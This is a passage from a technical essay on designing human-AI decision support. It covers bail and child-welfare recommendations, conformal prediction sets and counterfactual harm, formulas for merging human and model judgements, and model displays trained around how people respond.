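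Albright attributes the result to blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. She told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The results fit this explanation, but she did not measure blame directly, and the study's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website says more cautiously that recommendations may change the downside of certain decisions.

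A recommendation may discourage people from using information the model lacks. For example, hotline software might mark a report "screen out" when the screener has heard something worrying on the telephone. If she follows the default and the child comes to harm, she can point to the county's rule. If she overrides it and the investigation finds nothing, she alone is responsible for the decision. Showing only the score would remove the protection of following a rule, but when Kentucky judges had no recommendation, they required money bail from most defendants whom the system rated low or moderate risk. A county could instead keep the recommendation and record a reasoned override as an approved use of the system, so that screeners who override it are protected too.

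A jump in logged decisions at the risk threshold where the recommendation changes suggests that the recommendation is influencing people, if cases just above and below the threshold carry almost the same risk. If the displayed risk category changes at the same threshold, the analyst also needs data from before the recommendation existed, as Albright had, to separate the two effects.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

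Several of these checks need a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Asking for that judgement first also ensures that someone has looked at the case, but it does not teach people how to combine the two opinions. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with it, and the estimates of how badly radiologists combine evidence come partly from this group.

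Feedback is better suited to teaching that skill, and the practice rounds with house prices probably taught it. Feedback works best when the true answer arrives quickly for every case. On the hotline the answer arrives slowly, and in bail decisions it never arrives for people who stay in jail.

Feedback about removals would also teach a supervisor to stop sparing families a second investigation. The software should therefore ask for her prediction and her decision separately, and for her reason when they differ. The county can then use feedback to correct her predictions, and check whether her reasons fit what it wants screeners to protect.

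## Limiting the person to a short list of answers

To use advice well, a person has to judge when to follow it, and many of the radiologists and recruiters judged badly. Another kind of system leaves the person less to judge, because the model rules out most of the possible answers and the person has to choose from the rest. This is useful only when there are many possible answers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a telehealth doctor who has to identify a skin condition from a photograph.

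### Building the list

A *prediction set* is a short list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Its *coverage* is the share of cases in which the list contains the true answer. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with any trained model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version.

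The designer sets aside a calibration sample of n labelled cases that the model has never seen. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. The designer then chooses α, the share of lists that may miss the true answer, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new case, the list contains every answer for which 1 minus the model's probability is at or below the threshold.

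Suppose the calibration sample has 99 photographs and α is 0.05. The threshold is then the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.90, the list includes every condition that the model gives a probability of at least 10 percent. The doctor gets three conditions for a photograph that the model rates as 55 percent eczema, 25 percent psoriasis and 12 percent ringworm, but only eczema for one rated 93 percent eczema.

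The method guarantees that

1 − α ≤ P(true answer is on the list) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit also requires a rule for breaking ties. It works because the new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 99 old scores and itself. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of landing in the first 95. The model's quality does not enter into this argument. If its probabilities were random noise, the lists would still reach 95 percent coverage, but they would be too long to be useful.

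The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration sample, so a new camera or a different mix of patients can break it. Coverage is also an average over all patients, so it can hide differences between groups. If lists contain the true answer for 98 percent of patients with lighter skin, who are four-fifths of the total, and for 83 percent of the others, average coverage is still 95 percent. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes wrongly present the average as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. Designers can aim for the same coverage in each of several named groups, but this takes more data.

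### Shorter lists and missing answers

With a *strict* list, the person must choose an answer from it. Accuracy is then the coverage multiplied by how often the person picks correctly when the list contains the true answer. Shorter lists make picking easier but leave out the true answer more often. Suppose a doctor performs as follows.

| Coverage | Correct when the answer is on the list | Correct overall |
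|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84% | 83.2% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 85% | 96% | 81.6% |

The middle setting is best for this doctor, but the designer can find it only by knowing how she would choose from each list. The first systems used a formula to predict this. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, took a standard model from research on consumer choice, the multinomial logit. Let C(y, y′) be how often the expert, working unaided, answers y′ when the truth is y. If the list S contains y, the formula puts the expert's chance of choosing it at

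C(y, y) / Σ C(y, y′), summed over every answer y′ in S.

Suppose a doctor working unaided diagnoses patients who have eczema correctly 60 percent of the time, but says psoriasis 25 percent of the time and ringworm 10 percent. If she has to choose from a list of those three, she should be right 60/95 of the time, or 63 percent. Without ringworm on the list, the figure rises to 60/85, or 71 percent.

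The formula assumes that removing one answer leaves the relative appeal of the others unchanged, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Experiments on choice have often contradicted this assumption. If ringworm is removed from the list, a doctor who would have chosen it because of a ring-shaped rash may be more likely to switch to another ring-shaped condition than the formula predicts.

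Straitouri and colleagues tested their 2022 design on photographs in ten classes, which people unaided had labelled correctly 94.7 percent of the time. The formula they used to choose the lists predicted that people would be right 98.7 to 99.0 percent of the time with them, compared with 92.8 to 96.4 percent for the three classifiers alone. But nobody had used the lists, so these results depend on that formula. A harsher simulation assumed that removing wrong answers helped only when the true answer was the only one left. The lists still improved accuracy, because many of them contained only the true answer.

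### Monotonicity instead of a formula

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) dropped the formula and learned the best threshold from people's actual choices. They assumed only that removing wrong answers from a list never makes the right one harder to pick (*monotonicity*).

The assumption has a weaker and a stronger version, both about two lists that contain the true answer, where the longer list includes everything on the shorter one. In the weaker version, people are on average at least as likely to be right with the shorter list. In the stronger version, anyone who picks correctly from the longer list in a given case would also have picked correctly from the shorter one.

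The stronger version lets the designer learn about many thresholds from one answer, because conformal lists for the same case nest inside each other. If a participant chooses correctly from one list, she would also have been right with any shorter list that kept the true answer, and wrong with any that dropped it. If she chooses wrongly although the true answer is on the list, she would have been wrong with every longer list too. With 120 calibration images, there are at most 120 thresholds to compare. Testing the middle one of those remaining each time gives a result for all of them after about seven answers.

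Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez checked the weaker version of the assumption by grouping images by difficulty and comparing people's success with lists of different lengths. People did better with shorter lists, except on easy images, where they were nearly always right anyway. The researchers had too few answers to check each image separately, so exceptions could be hidden within a group. Nobody can check the stronger version directly, because a person can't judge the same image afresh with two different lists. As an indirect test, the researchers deliberately broke the assumption by shuffling each image's results across list lengths. Their method then chose a threshold that gave accuracy only 3.8 percent below the best available.

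### Strict and lenient lists

In their main experiment, 2,751 people recruited online made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 distorted photographs, each showing one of 16 things, such as a bear or a clock. Unaided, people were right 76.0 percent of the time and the classifier 84.8 percent. Some participants had strict lists, while others had *lenient* lists with an extra option, "Other", that let them give any of the remaining answers.

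People with strict lists were more accurate than those with lenient lists at every competitive threshold. With lenient lists, participants sometimes gave the right answer when the list had missed it, but more often they were wrong when the list contained it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez give this as the reason lenient lists did worse. But those errors include mistakes people made while choosing from the list, which a strict list would not have prevented. A better comparison would count only the errors people made by leaving a list that contained the right answer. The difference in accuracy holds whether or not their explanation is correct.

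This experiment is good evidence about people who have no side information. Participants and classifier judged the same distorted images, so no participant had extra information, like Professor Glotz's broken leg, that would be a reason to choose "Other". The participants were also not specialists.

Lenient lists, which let people choose answers outside them, can still help. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such lists in a randomised trial with 450 people on three tasks: recognising objects, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with no help or with fixed lists of three answers that had the same coverage. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1 percent of the time with conformal lists and 55.4 percent with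 fixed ones. The model alone was right 67.2 percent of the time on that task, and it was also more accurate than people with lists on the names task.

Participants knew how often the conformal lists contained the right answer, and they chose answers outside the lists about as often as the lists were wrong. In the emotion task, the stated coverage was 92 percent and people chose from the list 92 percent of the time. They may have recognized which lists were wrong, but the rates would be the same if they had rejected 8 percent of the lists at random.

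More recent work extends the approach beyond one person making one decision. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) adapts prediction sets to several experts working with one system. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested strict lists of actions on 1,600 people playing a game about fighting a forest fire. At each step, an AI rated every burning tile, and players could put out only those rated close to the best. At the best setting, players scored 29.65 percent higher than players without help and 2.31 percent higher than the AI alone.

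A designer who tries every setting should not end up worse off on average, because the settings range from a list of one action, which lets the AI decide, to a list of every action. But this applies only to the score, which in this game depended on how many tiles burned. If one tile had contained a village that the AI didn't know about, a player might have had no way to save it.

### Cases the person would have got right alone

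A strict list can raise average accuracy and still lead a person to get some answers wrong that they would have gotten right unaided. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this *counterfactual harm* in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*.

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients and would diagnose 760 correctly unaided. A strict list with 95 percent coverage leaves out the true condition for 50 patients, 20 of whom she would have diagnosed correctly. With the list, she diagnoses 855 patients correctly. If the stronger version of monotonicity holds, the list corrects 115 of her mistakes and causes 20 new ones, so the harm is 2 percent. A hospital can estimate this harm before launch from a sample of doctors' unaided diagnoses, by counting the correct diagnoses that the list would have ruled out.

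If only the weaker version holds, the harm could be much greater. A list might confuse the doctor about some patients even when it contains the true condition, as long as it helps her with at least as many others. It can help only with patients she would have gotten wrong without it, and there are 210 of these among the 950 whose true condition is on the list. So it could harm up to 210 more, which puts the total between 2 and 23 percent. The researchers concede that this range is often wide.

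They also give a way to cap the harm. Under the stronger assumption, the designer lengthens the lists until

(harmful cases in the calibration sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the cap.

With 499 calibration cases and a cap of 2 percent, the lists may rule out at most nine diagnoses that doctors got right alone. In tests on the distorted photographs, every setting that shortened any lists caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a cap of 1 percent. The cap treats all mistakes as equally serious, and because it limits only the average harm, one group of patients could bear most of it.

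### What a strict list takes away

In the arrangement that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found most accurate, people cannot choose an answer that the list omits. Suppose the telehealth doctor's patient mentions a recent trip to a country where a parasitic skin disease is common. The model has only the photograph and gives the disease a 1 percent chance, so the disease is not on the list. Coverage may still be 95 percent over all patients, but it could be close to zero for patients with this disease and history. Hullman and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on the model's information can be wrong for someone who knows more. They add that putting people in charge of final decisions makes little sense if those people know nothing about how the facts of a case relate to its outcome.

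Choosing lists only for accuracy can even remove the most likely answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, with chances of 40, 35 and 25 percent. The person never confuses the second with the third but often mistakes either for the first. The best conformal list contains all three, and the person is right 49 percent of the time. A list of only the second and third raises this to 60 percent, but the person is then always wrong when the first is true. The paper proves that finding the most accurate list is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general. Its faster approximation did better than conformal lists in simulations, which again used the discrete-choice formula to simulate people's choices. A hospital that cares about rare but dangerous diseases would need to reject some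 of the lists this method produces.

The restriction matters more when the list contains actions. A doctor limited to a list of diagnoses may still be free to choose the treatment. But suppose the hotline software offered a supervisor only "investigate today" and "investigate this week" for a high-scoring report. If she knew that a colleague had closed a case on the same family last week, she could not spare them another investigation, even though the county's accuracy figures might improve.

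A strict list can also hide the cases where it leaves out the correct answer. If the doctor must record a condition from the list, and the hospital later treats her entry as the truth, the travel-related disease disappears from the data and measured coverage rises to 100 percent. The hospital therefore needs outcomes from another source, such as laboratory tests.

### Letting people leave the list

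Straitouri and colleagues acknowledged in their 2022 paper that experts should be able, in extreme circumstances, to switch off a system that limits their answers, and compared such a system to the automatic limits on what a pilot can do. Letting experts leave the list can cause errors, because when the list contains the true answer, any answer outside it is wrong.

In the example of 1,000 patients, letting the doctor leave the list could at best recover the 20 diagnoses she missed because of the list, raising her total from 855 correct to 875. When the list contains the true condition, she picks it 90 percent of the time, so each time she leaves such a list by mistake, she loses 0.9 of a correct diagnosis on average. The 20 recovered diagnoses would make up for 22 of these mistakes, or about one in 43 of the lists that contain the true condition. If she makes more mistakes than that, the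 strict list is more accurate.

People who chose "Other" in the experiment did not have to give a reason. A hospital could let the doctor choose an answer outside the list only if she names a fact the model lacks or a consideration its objective omits. This should discourage her from rejecting the list only because she looked again at the same photograph, but it would also discard anything she sees there that the model missed. No experiment described here tested such a rule. The rule would also bring back part of the problem strict lists were meant to avoid, because she would again have to judge when the system is wrong.

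When a person leaves the list to protect a value the model omits, such as sparing a family a second investigation, evaluators should count that case separately, because an accuracy test can count it as a mistake. Tightening the rule for leaving the list until measured accuracy recovers would remove the discretion that the county kept its supervisors to exercise.

After a strict system launches, the hospital also stops getting the unaided answers it needs to estimate harm. It could keep collecting them by showing no list for a random 5 percent of patients. The doctor is right 76 percent of the time unaided and 85.5 percent with lists, so this would mean about five fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

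Strict lists suit work such as sorting photographs, where each item has one true answer and people see only what the model sees. In medicine and child welfare, a patient or caller may supply the decisive fact, so the case for letting people answer outside the list is much stronger, even if it somewhat lowers measured accuracy. Hullman and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about the best coverage from any single experiment, and the same caution applies to the finding that strict lists work better.

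## Combining a human and a machine judgement by formula

The person and the model can judge each case separately, and a formula can then combine their judgements into one prediction. The person no longer chooses the answer, as she does when picking from a short list, but she can contribute what she knows without deciding how much to trust the model, a decision the radiologists made badly.

The person has to judge before seeing the model's answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes in a review of research on crowds that seeing other people's predictions can make opinions more alike and the combined forecast worse. Consulting a chatbot before giving an "independent" opinion may cause the same problem.

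### Two votes on one question

Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a condition. A doctor is right 70 percent of the time, a model is right 80 percent of the time, and both say yes. The doctor's answer multiplies the odds by 70/30, or about 2.3, and the model's multiplies them by 80/20, or 4. If their evidence is independent, the odds become

1 × (70/30) × (80/20) ≈ 9.3 to 1,

which is a probability of about 90 percent. Independence here means that, among patients with the same true condition, the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model has already made full use of everything the doctor saw, her answer adds nothing and the probability stays at 80 percent. The two answers alone cannot show which figure is right.

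The difference between independent and repeated evidence is larger for rare conditions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70 percent of the people who have it and 1 percent of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5 percent, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1 percent. If the second flag only repeats the evidence behind the first, the probability stays at 6.5 percent. A hospital that treated everyone with two flags would then mostly be treating people without the disease.

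Agreement makes an answer more credible, but it does not by itself make the team more accurate. When the doctor and the model in the first example disagree, the model is more likely to be right, so the formula always gives the model's answer and is right 80 percent of the time. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) points out that a weighted vote between two parties can never be more accurate than the better one.

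The formula needs the model's confidence in each case. Suppose the model is 95 percent sure on half the cases and 65 percent sure on the rest, and is right that often. The doctor's vote then outweighs the model's on the 65 percent cases, and overall accuracy rises to 82.5 percent. A deferral system that sent her those cases would be equally accurate. With more than two possible answers, merging can be more accurate than deferral, because her vote can decide between the model's leading candidates.

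### A table of the person's past mistakes

Kerrigan and colleagues use a *confusion matrix*, a table that records how often the person gives each answer for each true answer. If the person says i, the probability that the true answer is j is

φ_ij · m_j / Σ_k φ_ik · m_k.

Here φ_ij is how often the person says i when the truth is j, and m_j is the model's probability for j. The method first corrects the model's probabilities, because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

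Suppose a model gives a skin photograph a 55 percent chance of eczema, 35 percent of psoriasis and 10 percent of ringworm, and the doctor says psoriasis. In past cases, she said psoriasis for 70 percent of patients who had it, 25 percent of those with eczema and 5 percent of those with ringworm. Multiplying the model's probability for each disease by the doctor's rate for that disease gives 0.245 for psoriasis, 0.138 for eczema and 0.005 for ringworm. Dividing by the total gives psoriasis a 63 percent chance, so the combined answer matches the doctor's.

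Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs labelled by people recruited online. On the first set, people were wrong 4.6 percent of the time, the model 6.1 percent and the combination 2.9 percent. On the second, which used distorted photographs, the error rates were 10.0, 11.1 and 6.6 percent. The combination needed as few as ten labelled cases to beat both the people and the model, partly because its starting assumption is that the person is about as accurate as the model. When the researchers gave the formula only the model's answers, without its probabilities, the combination did not beat the more accurate of the two on the first set.

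Correcting a model's overconfidence matters even though it does not change the model's own answers. If the model is overconfident, the formula gives the person's judgement too little weight, and the combination's error rate moves towards the model's. Underconfidence has the opposite effect.

A confusion matrix gives the same vote the same weight every time, whether the doctor is following a hunch or has just learned a decisive fact. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that the merged probability can lose some of what the person knows, because she supplies a single label without saying how unsure she is. They also prove that the independence assumption fails as the model approaches the best possible use of the shared data, which makes the merged probabilities increasingly unreliable. In the opening example, the formula would still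 give 90 percent when the right figure had become 80. A hospital therefore has to retest the formula whenever it upgrades its model.

### How different the errors have to be

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) estimated how much people's and models' judgements overlap instead of assuming there was no overlap. They collected 28,997 classifications of 4,800 distorted images from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same images. The statistical model assumes that a person and a network each have a hidden score for every possible label, and that the right label's score is higher on average. It estimates the correlation between the person's scores and the network's.

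The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. This lower correlation is why a person and a network could do better together than two people or two networks, even when one of them was less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues test for complementarity by comparing the mixed pair with pairs of people and pairs of networks, whereas most research compares it with one person or one model.

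The team passed this test only when its two members had similar accuracy. Define skill as the gap between a party's average scores for right and wrong labels, and assume that both parties' scores are equally noisy. If the correlation is 0.4 between a person and a network and 0.7 between two people, the published formula implies that the network needs about 79 percent of the person's skill to be more useful to her than a second person. If her correlation with the network were also 0.79, the network would add nothing. The same calculation applies when the model is the stronger party, so as models improve, a second model may become a better partner for a model than a person is.

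Asking people how confident they are helps the formula separate their guesses from what they know. On the most distorted images, combining only the labels chosen by the person and the network gave 63.6 percent accuracy. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6 percent, while adding the network's confidence instead raised it to 70.7 percent. Using both, and correcting for each party's typical mistakes, raised accuracy to 74.8 percent.

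Results with language models are mixed. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that groups combining physicians and language models beat groups of either kind alone on more than 2,000 written medical cases. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found the opposite in a tournament that ranked business ventures. Simple merging pulls a strong ranking towards a weaker one, and merging the best model's ranking with the best human's lowered the correlation with actual outcomes from 0.74 for the model alone to 0.67.

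### The No Free Lunch theorem

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given an 80 percent chance happen 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, whether it averages two forecasts or follows the more confident one, is in some situation less accurate than the worse of the two forecasters. The only exceptions are rules that essentially always follow the same forecaster.

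A small example, built from a step in their proof, shows how this happens.

| Cases | True answer | Model's chance of yes | Person's chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |

A model and a person, both calibrated, judge the same 17 yes-or-no cases. The model gives yes a probability of 80 percent in 15 cases, of which 12 are yes, and the person gives it 40 percent in five, of which two are yes. The same three cases are no in both groups, and each party is certain of yes, correctly, in its remaining cases. In another 17 cases the roles are swapped. Alone, the model and the person each get 29 of the 34 right. Averaging gets 28, because it gives 60 percent, and so answers yes, for the six cases whose true answer is no. Following the more confident party also gets 28.

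The model's 80 percent is right on average across all the cases given that figure, but it is badly wrong for those where the person says 40 percent, because none of them is a yes. Someone with a record of past pairs of forecasts would notice this and could get all 34 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful merging needs either independent predictions or data on how often each pair of predictions occurs with each outcome.

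Under the theorem, the only kind of collaboration with a guarantee is one in which one party decides every case unless the other is completely certain. In the example, following the model except when the person is certain gets 31 cases right. A person who knows about Professor Glotz's broken leg could use this exception, but the guarantee holds only if she is never wrong when she is certain, so 95 percent confidence is not enough. In practice, an organisation would have to count how often people are right when they say they are certain.

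The theorem shows that bad situations exist, but not how common they are. It also concerns the number of yes-or-no questions answered correctly. Averaging two probabilities never gives a larger squared error than the worse of the two, so merging is safer when the output is a probability that nobody has to turn into a decision.

### Counting shared evidence twice

Where evidence overlaps, a formula that assumes independence repeats the radiologists' mistake of counting it twice, which researchers call *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* measures the overlap by λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. It then calculates the average squared error of someone who ignores the overlap:

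1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

The three τ terms measure the strength of what everyone knew beforehand, the person's evidence, and the AI's evidence. The second term is the penalty for overlap. The table sets τ_0 and τ_H to 1 and λ to 0.7.

| Strength of AI's evidence | Person alone | Merged, ignoring overlap | Merged correctly | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
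| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Combining a person's judgement with a weaker AI's makes it slightly worse, and combining it with an equally good AI's helps a little, but a stronger AI does better alone. If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, adding the AI's judgement always helps, even when the person ignores the overlap. With these values, if more than 75 percent of the evidence overlaps, merging the judgements while ignoring the overlap never beats both the person and the AI.

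The paper argues that λ stays roughly the same as an AI improves, as long as the AI keeps using the same pool of information. A new kind of input changes λ, as happened when the Allegheny tool began to use the allegation. The paper recommends training models to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap. These results come from a mathematical model that assumes the person makes no other mistake, so the thresholds are better treated as a guide to direction than as settings for a real system.

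### Guaranteeing a gain from an unfamiliar model

Correctly combining a person's forecasts with an AI's requires data on outcomes, which may take years to arrive. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study how a forecaster can safely use an AI's forecasts before outcomes are known. She can easily compare the AI's forecasts with her own, but she knows only that the AI tracks the truth to some minimum degree. Their rule takes the part of the AI's forecast that hers does not predict and adds a small fraction of it to hers.

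They prove that this reduces her average squared error if the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or *negatively* correlated, so that the AI tends to guess too low when she guesses too high. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when

γ < δ · (share of the variance in her forecasts that is error).

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If a fifth of the variance in her forecasts is error, γ has to be less than a fifth of δ. The more accurate her forecasts are, the harder this condition is to meet. Using the AI can therefore help even if the two sets of errors are not negatively correlated, but the case for using it then depends more on her own forecasts being inaccurate.

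Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5, a language model from 2025. The correlation between the people's errors and the model's was 0.96 on a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social-science experiments. The first figure probably overstates how much they misjudged in the same way, because two forecasters who both say 60 percent will both be too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, whatever evidence each used. The human forecasts of future events also had an average squared error of 0.51, about twice what answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question would give.

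Prompting the AI to think differently turned the correlation negative in only one of 12 tests, where a prompt for contrarian reasoning about the experiments lowered it to −0.34. The AI's own squared error rose by 23 percent, but combining its forecasts with people's reduced the error by about 6 percent compared with the best use of people's forecasts alone. With the ordinary prompt, the reduction was about 3 percent. Choosing the most accurate model can therefore make the combined forecasts less accurate than choosing another model would.

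### Adding a veto

All these formulas treat the person's answer as evidence about the predicted outcome. Suppose a county investigates whenever the combined chance of a child's removal is above 50 percent. The model gives 80 percent, and a supervisor agrees that removal is likely, but she wants to spare the family a second investigation. An honest vote would raise the combined chance further. If she instead votes "no removal" against her own prediction, and her past accuracy is 70 percent, the formula in the opening example still gives 63 percent and the investigation goes ahead.

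A better formula cannot fix this, because her objection is not about whether the child will be removed. She needs a separate veto that lets her change the decision after the formula has run. As with advice, the software should record her prediction and her decision separately, here by showing her the merged result before asking whether she wants to veto it. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that opaque merging can reduce people's autonomy and lead them to disengage, which is another reason to show her how much her prediction counted.

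The county should keep vetoes out of the confusion matrix and, as with other overrides, record the reason for each. Comparing a supervisor's vetoes with her votes would help check those reasons. If she vetoes almost only when the formula has outvoted her, she may be using the veto to restore her own prediction. When she vetoes a decision after predicting the same outcome as the formula, she is probably objecting to something the prediction leaves out.

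## Designing what the machine shows around how people respond

A merging formula corrects for a person's habits after she has judged the case. A designer can also change what the machine shows her so that she judges better. A more accurate model does not necessarily improve her judgment, as the radiologists' results showed.

Ordinary training chooses a model f that makes the average of ℓ(y, f(x)) small, where ℓ is the loss, x the record and y the outcome. The alternative puts the person inside the loss. It chooses the display γ that makes the average of

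ℓ(y, h(γ(x)))

small, where h is the person's way of turning a display into a decision. Hilgard and colleagues treat ordinary training as the special case in which the display is a prediction and the person always follows it.

### Training against a stand-in for the person

To improve a display in small steps, training has to know how a slight change in it would change the decision. A person who answers "approve" or "deny" can't supply that, so Hilgard and colleagues train a second network to imitate her. They call this stand-in "h-hat". The method works as follows:

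1. A first network turns each record into a short list of numbers, and a fixed drawing routine turns the numbers into a picture.
2. People look at the pictures and make decisions.
3. The stand-in learns to predict those decisions from the numbers.
4. Training adjusts the first network, leaving the stand-in alone, until the stand-in's decisions have a lower loss.
5. People look at the new pictures, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

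The stand-in only has to be accurate for pictures close to the current ones, because it is used to find which small changes would help. It goes out of date as the pictures change, so the method keeps returning to real people.

The first experiment used clouds of 40 points in three dimensions. From the right angle the points formed an X or an O, and from most other angles they looked like noise. Twelve computer science students labelled 15 flat plots in each of five rounds, and the method changed the viewing angle between rounds. Average accuracy rose from 68 to 91 percent, and nine students got every plot right in the last round. The students never received a prediction or the correct answers. Some of the gain could come from practice, since the comparison is between each student's first and last rounds. The experiment also showed that people could find the points unreadable from an angle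 at which a machine classifier was always right.

In the second experiment, online workers made about 6,000 decisions on whether to approve past loans. Some workers saw a face beside each application. It represented an algorithmic assistant, not the applicant, and the system learned through training which expression to show. Workers were right 57.5 percent of the time without advice and 69 percent with the face after six rounds. Those shown a predicted probability instead did about as well as those shown the face, and the model alone was right 73 percent of the time. But the face did seem to change how people worked. Of the workers who saw it, 83 percent said they used the loan data at least as much as the advice, compared with 47 percent of those who saw the probability.

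### Leaving room for a fact the model lacks

The third experiment, a simulation, is the one that bears on side information. A patient's risk was the sum of three things: diabetes (0 or 1), heart disease (0 or 1) and the delay before reaching the emergency room (0 to 3). Only the doctor knew the delay. The model also had the patient's race and income, which had no effect on risk but were partly correlated with the delay.

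A model trained for accuracy gives race and income some weight as a rough substitute for the delay. A doctor who then adds the delay herself counts it twice. A more cautious doctor sees the weight on race and income, assumes the model has already accounted for the delay, and leaves it out. The trained display avoided both mistakes by learning weights that suited how the doctor would respond. For the cautious doctor, it dropped race and income and left her to account for the delay.

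| How the simulated doctor uses the delay | Accuracy with the ordinary model | Accuracy with the trained display |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds it | 67.4% | 100% |
| Adds it more often when race and income have little weight | 89.4% | 100% |
| The same, but knows only whether the delay was long | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Never uses it | 89.1% | 89.1% |

The model alone scored 89.0 percent. Training did not need a record of the delay because the delay could be inferred from the outcome. For example, if a patient with diabetes and no heart disease turned out to have a risk of 3, the delay must have been 2.

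This is the clearest demonstration of a display that allows for what the person knows, but the researchers specified how the doctors would behave, and real outcomes rarely reveal the missing fact so plainly. Training also minimises average loss across patients, so a fact that matters to one patient in a thousand, like Professor Glotz's broken leg, has almost no influence on the resulting display.

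### A person who stays the same, and a loss someone can write down

Hilgard and colleagues explicitly assume that h is fixed, so that people respond to a given display tomorrow as they do today, and that the designer knows the loss.

People learn, which weakens the first assumption. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti and Donahue (2025) study an algorithm that chooses which facts a person considers. It can show facts she already understands, which helps now, or more informative ones that she will misjudge until she learns their importance. The longer the algorithm's horizon, the more it favours the informative facts. A system designed around a stand-in fitted to a screener's first week would keep showing her what suited a beginner. People may also use help that the designer did not model. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) considers decision-makers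 who combine a system's recommendation with advice from their own AI assistant. A stand-in fitted before they had that assistant would no longer describe them.

A large recent test shows how far a stand-in can drift from people's behavior even when people stay the same. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether short texts came from a person or an AI. A language model gave them hints, such as "Look for em dashes", but no verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions, fitted a stand-in to them, and trained the language model to write hints that led the stand-in to the right answer. They then tested the trained model on 1,277 people.

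People were right 50.2 percent of the time with the text alone, no better than guessing, and 63.8 percent of the time with the trained hints. They were right at most 55.2 percent of the time with hints trained to be ones people liked, or with hints trained on a language model playing the part of the volunteers. With the untrained hints, the language model was right 76.4 percent of the time and real people 51.3 percent, so the model was a poor guide to what people needed.

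The stand-in fitted to real people overestimated how well they would do with the hints tuned to it. It predicted 71.2 percent accuracy, and people achieved 63.7. For three other sets of hints, its overall prediction was either right or too low. Training favors hints that score well with the stand-in, even when they do so because of its errors, and here the stand-in was never refitted to people's responses to the new hints. Hints tuned this way therefore still need to be tested on people.

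### Recommendations for people who ignore some of them

A designer can also plan around a simpler fact about people, which is that they follow some recommendations and disregard others. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, consider a manager who may get "hire", "don't hire" or no recommendation at all. They assume that a recommendation never pushes her the opposite way (another use of the word *monotonicity*). For any applicant she then either complies or ignores the recommendation and does what she would have done without one. The average loss becomes

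E[ ℓ(Y, R) · 1{she complies} + ℓ(Y, D) · 1{she ignores R, or R is blank} ],

where R is the recommendation and D is her own choice. Only the first term depends directly on whether the recommendation is right. A designer who knows where she will ignore it can stop trying to be right there and concentrate on the other cases.

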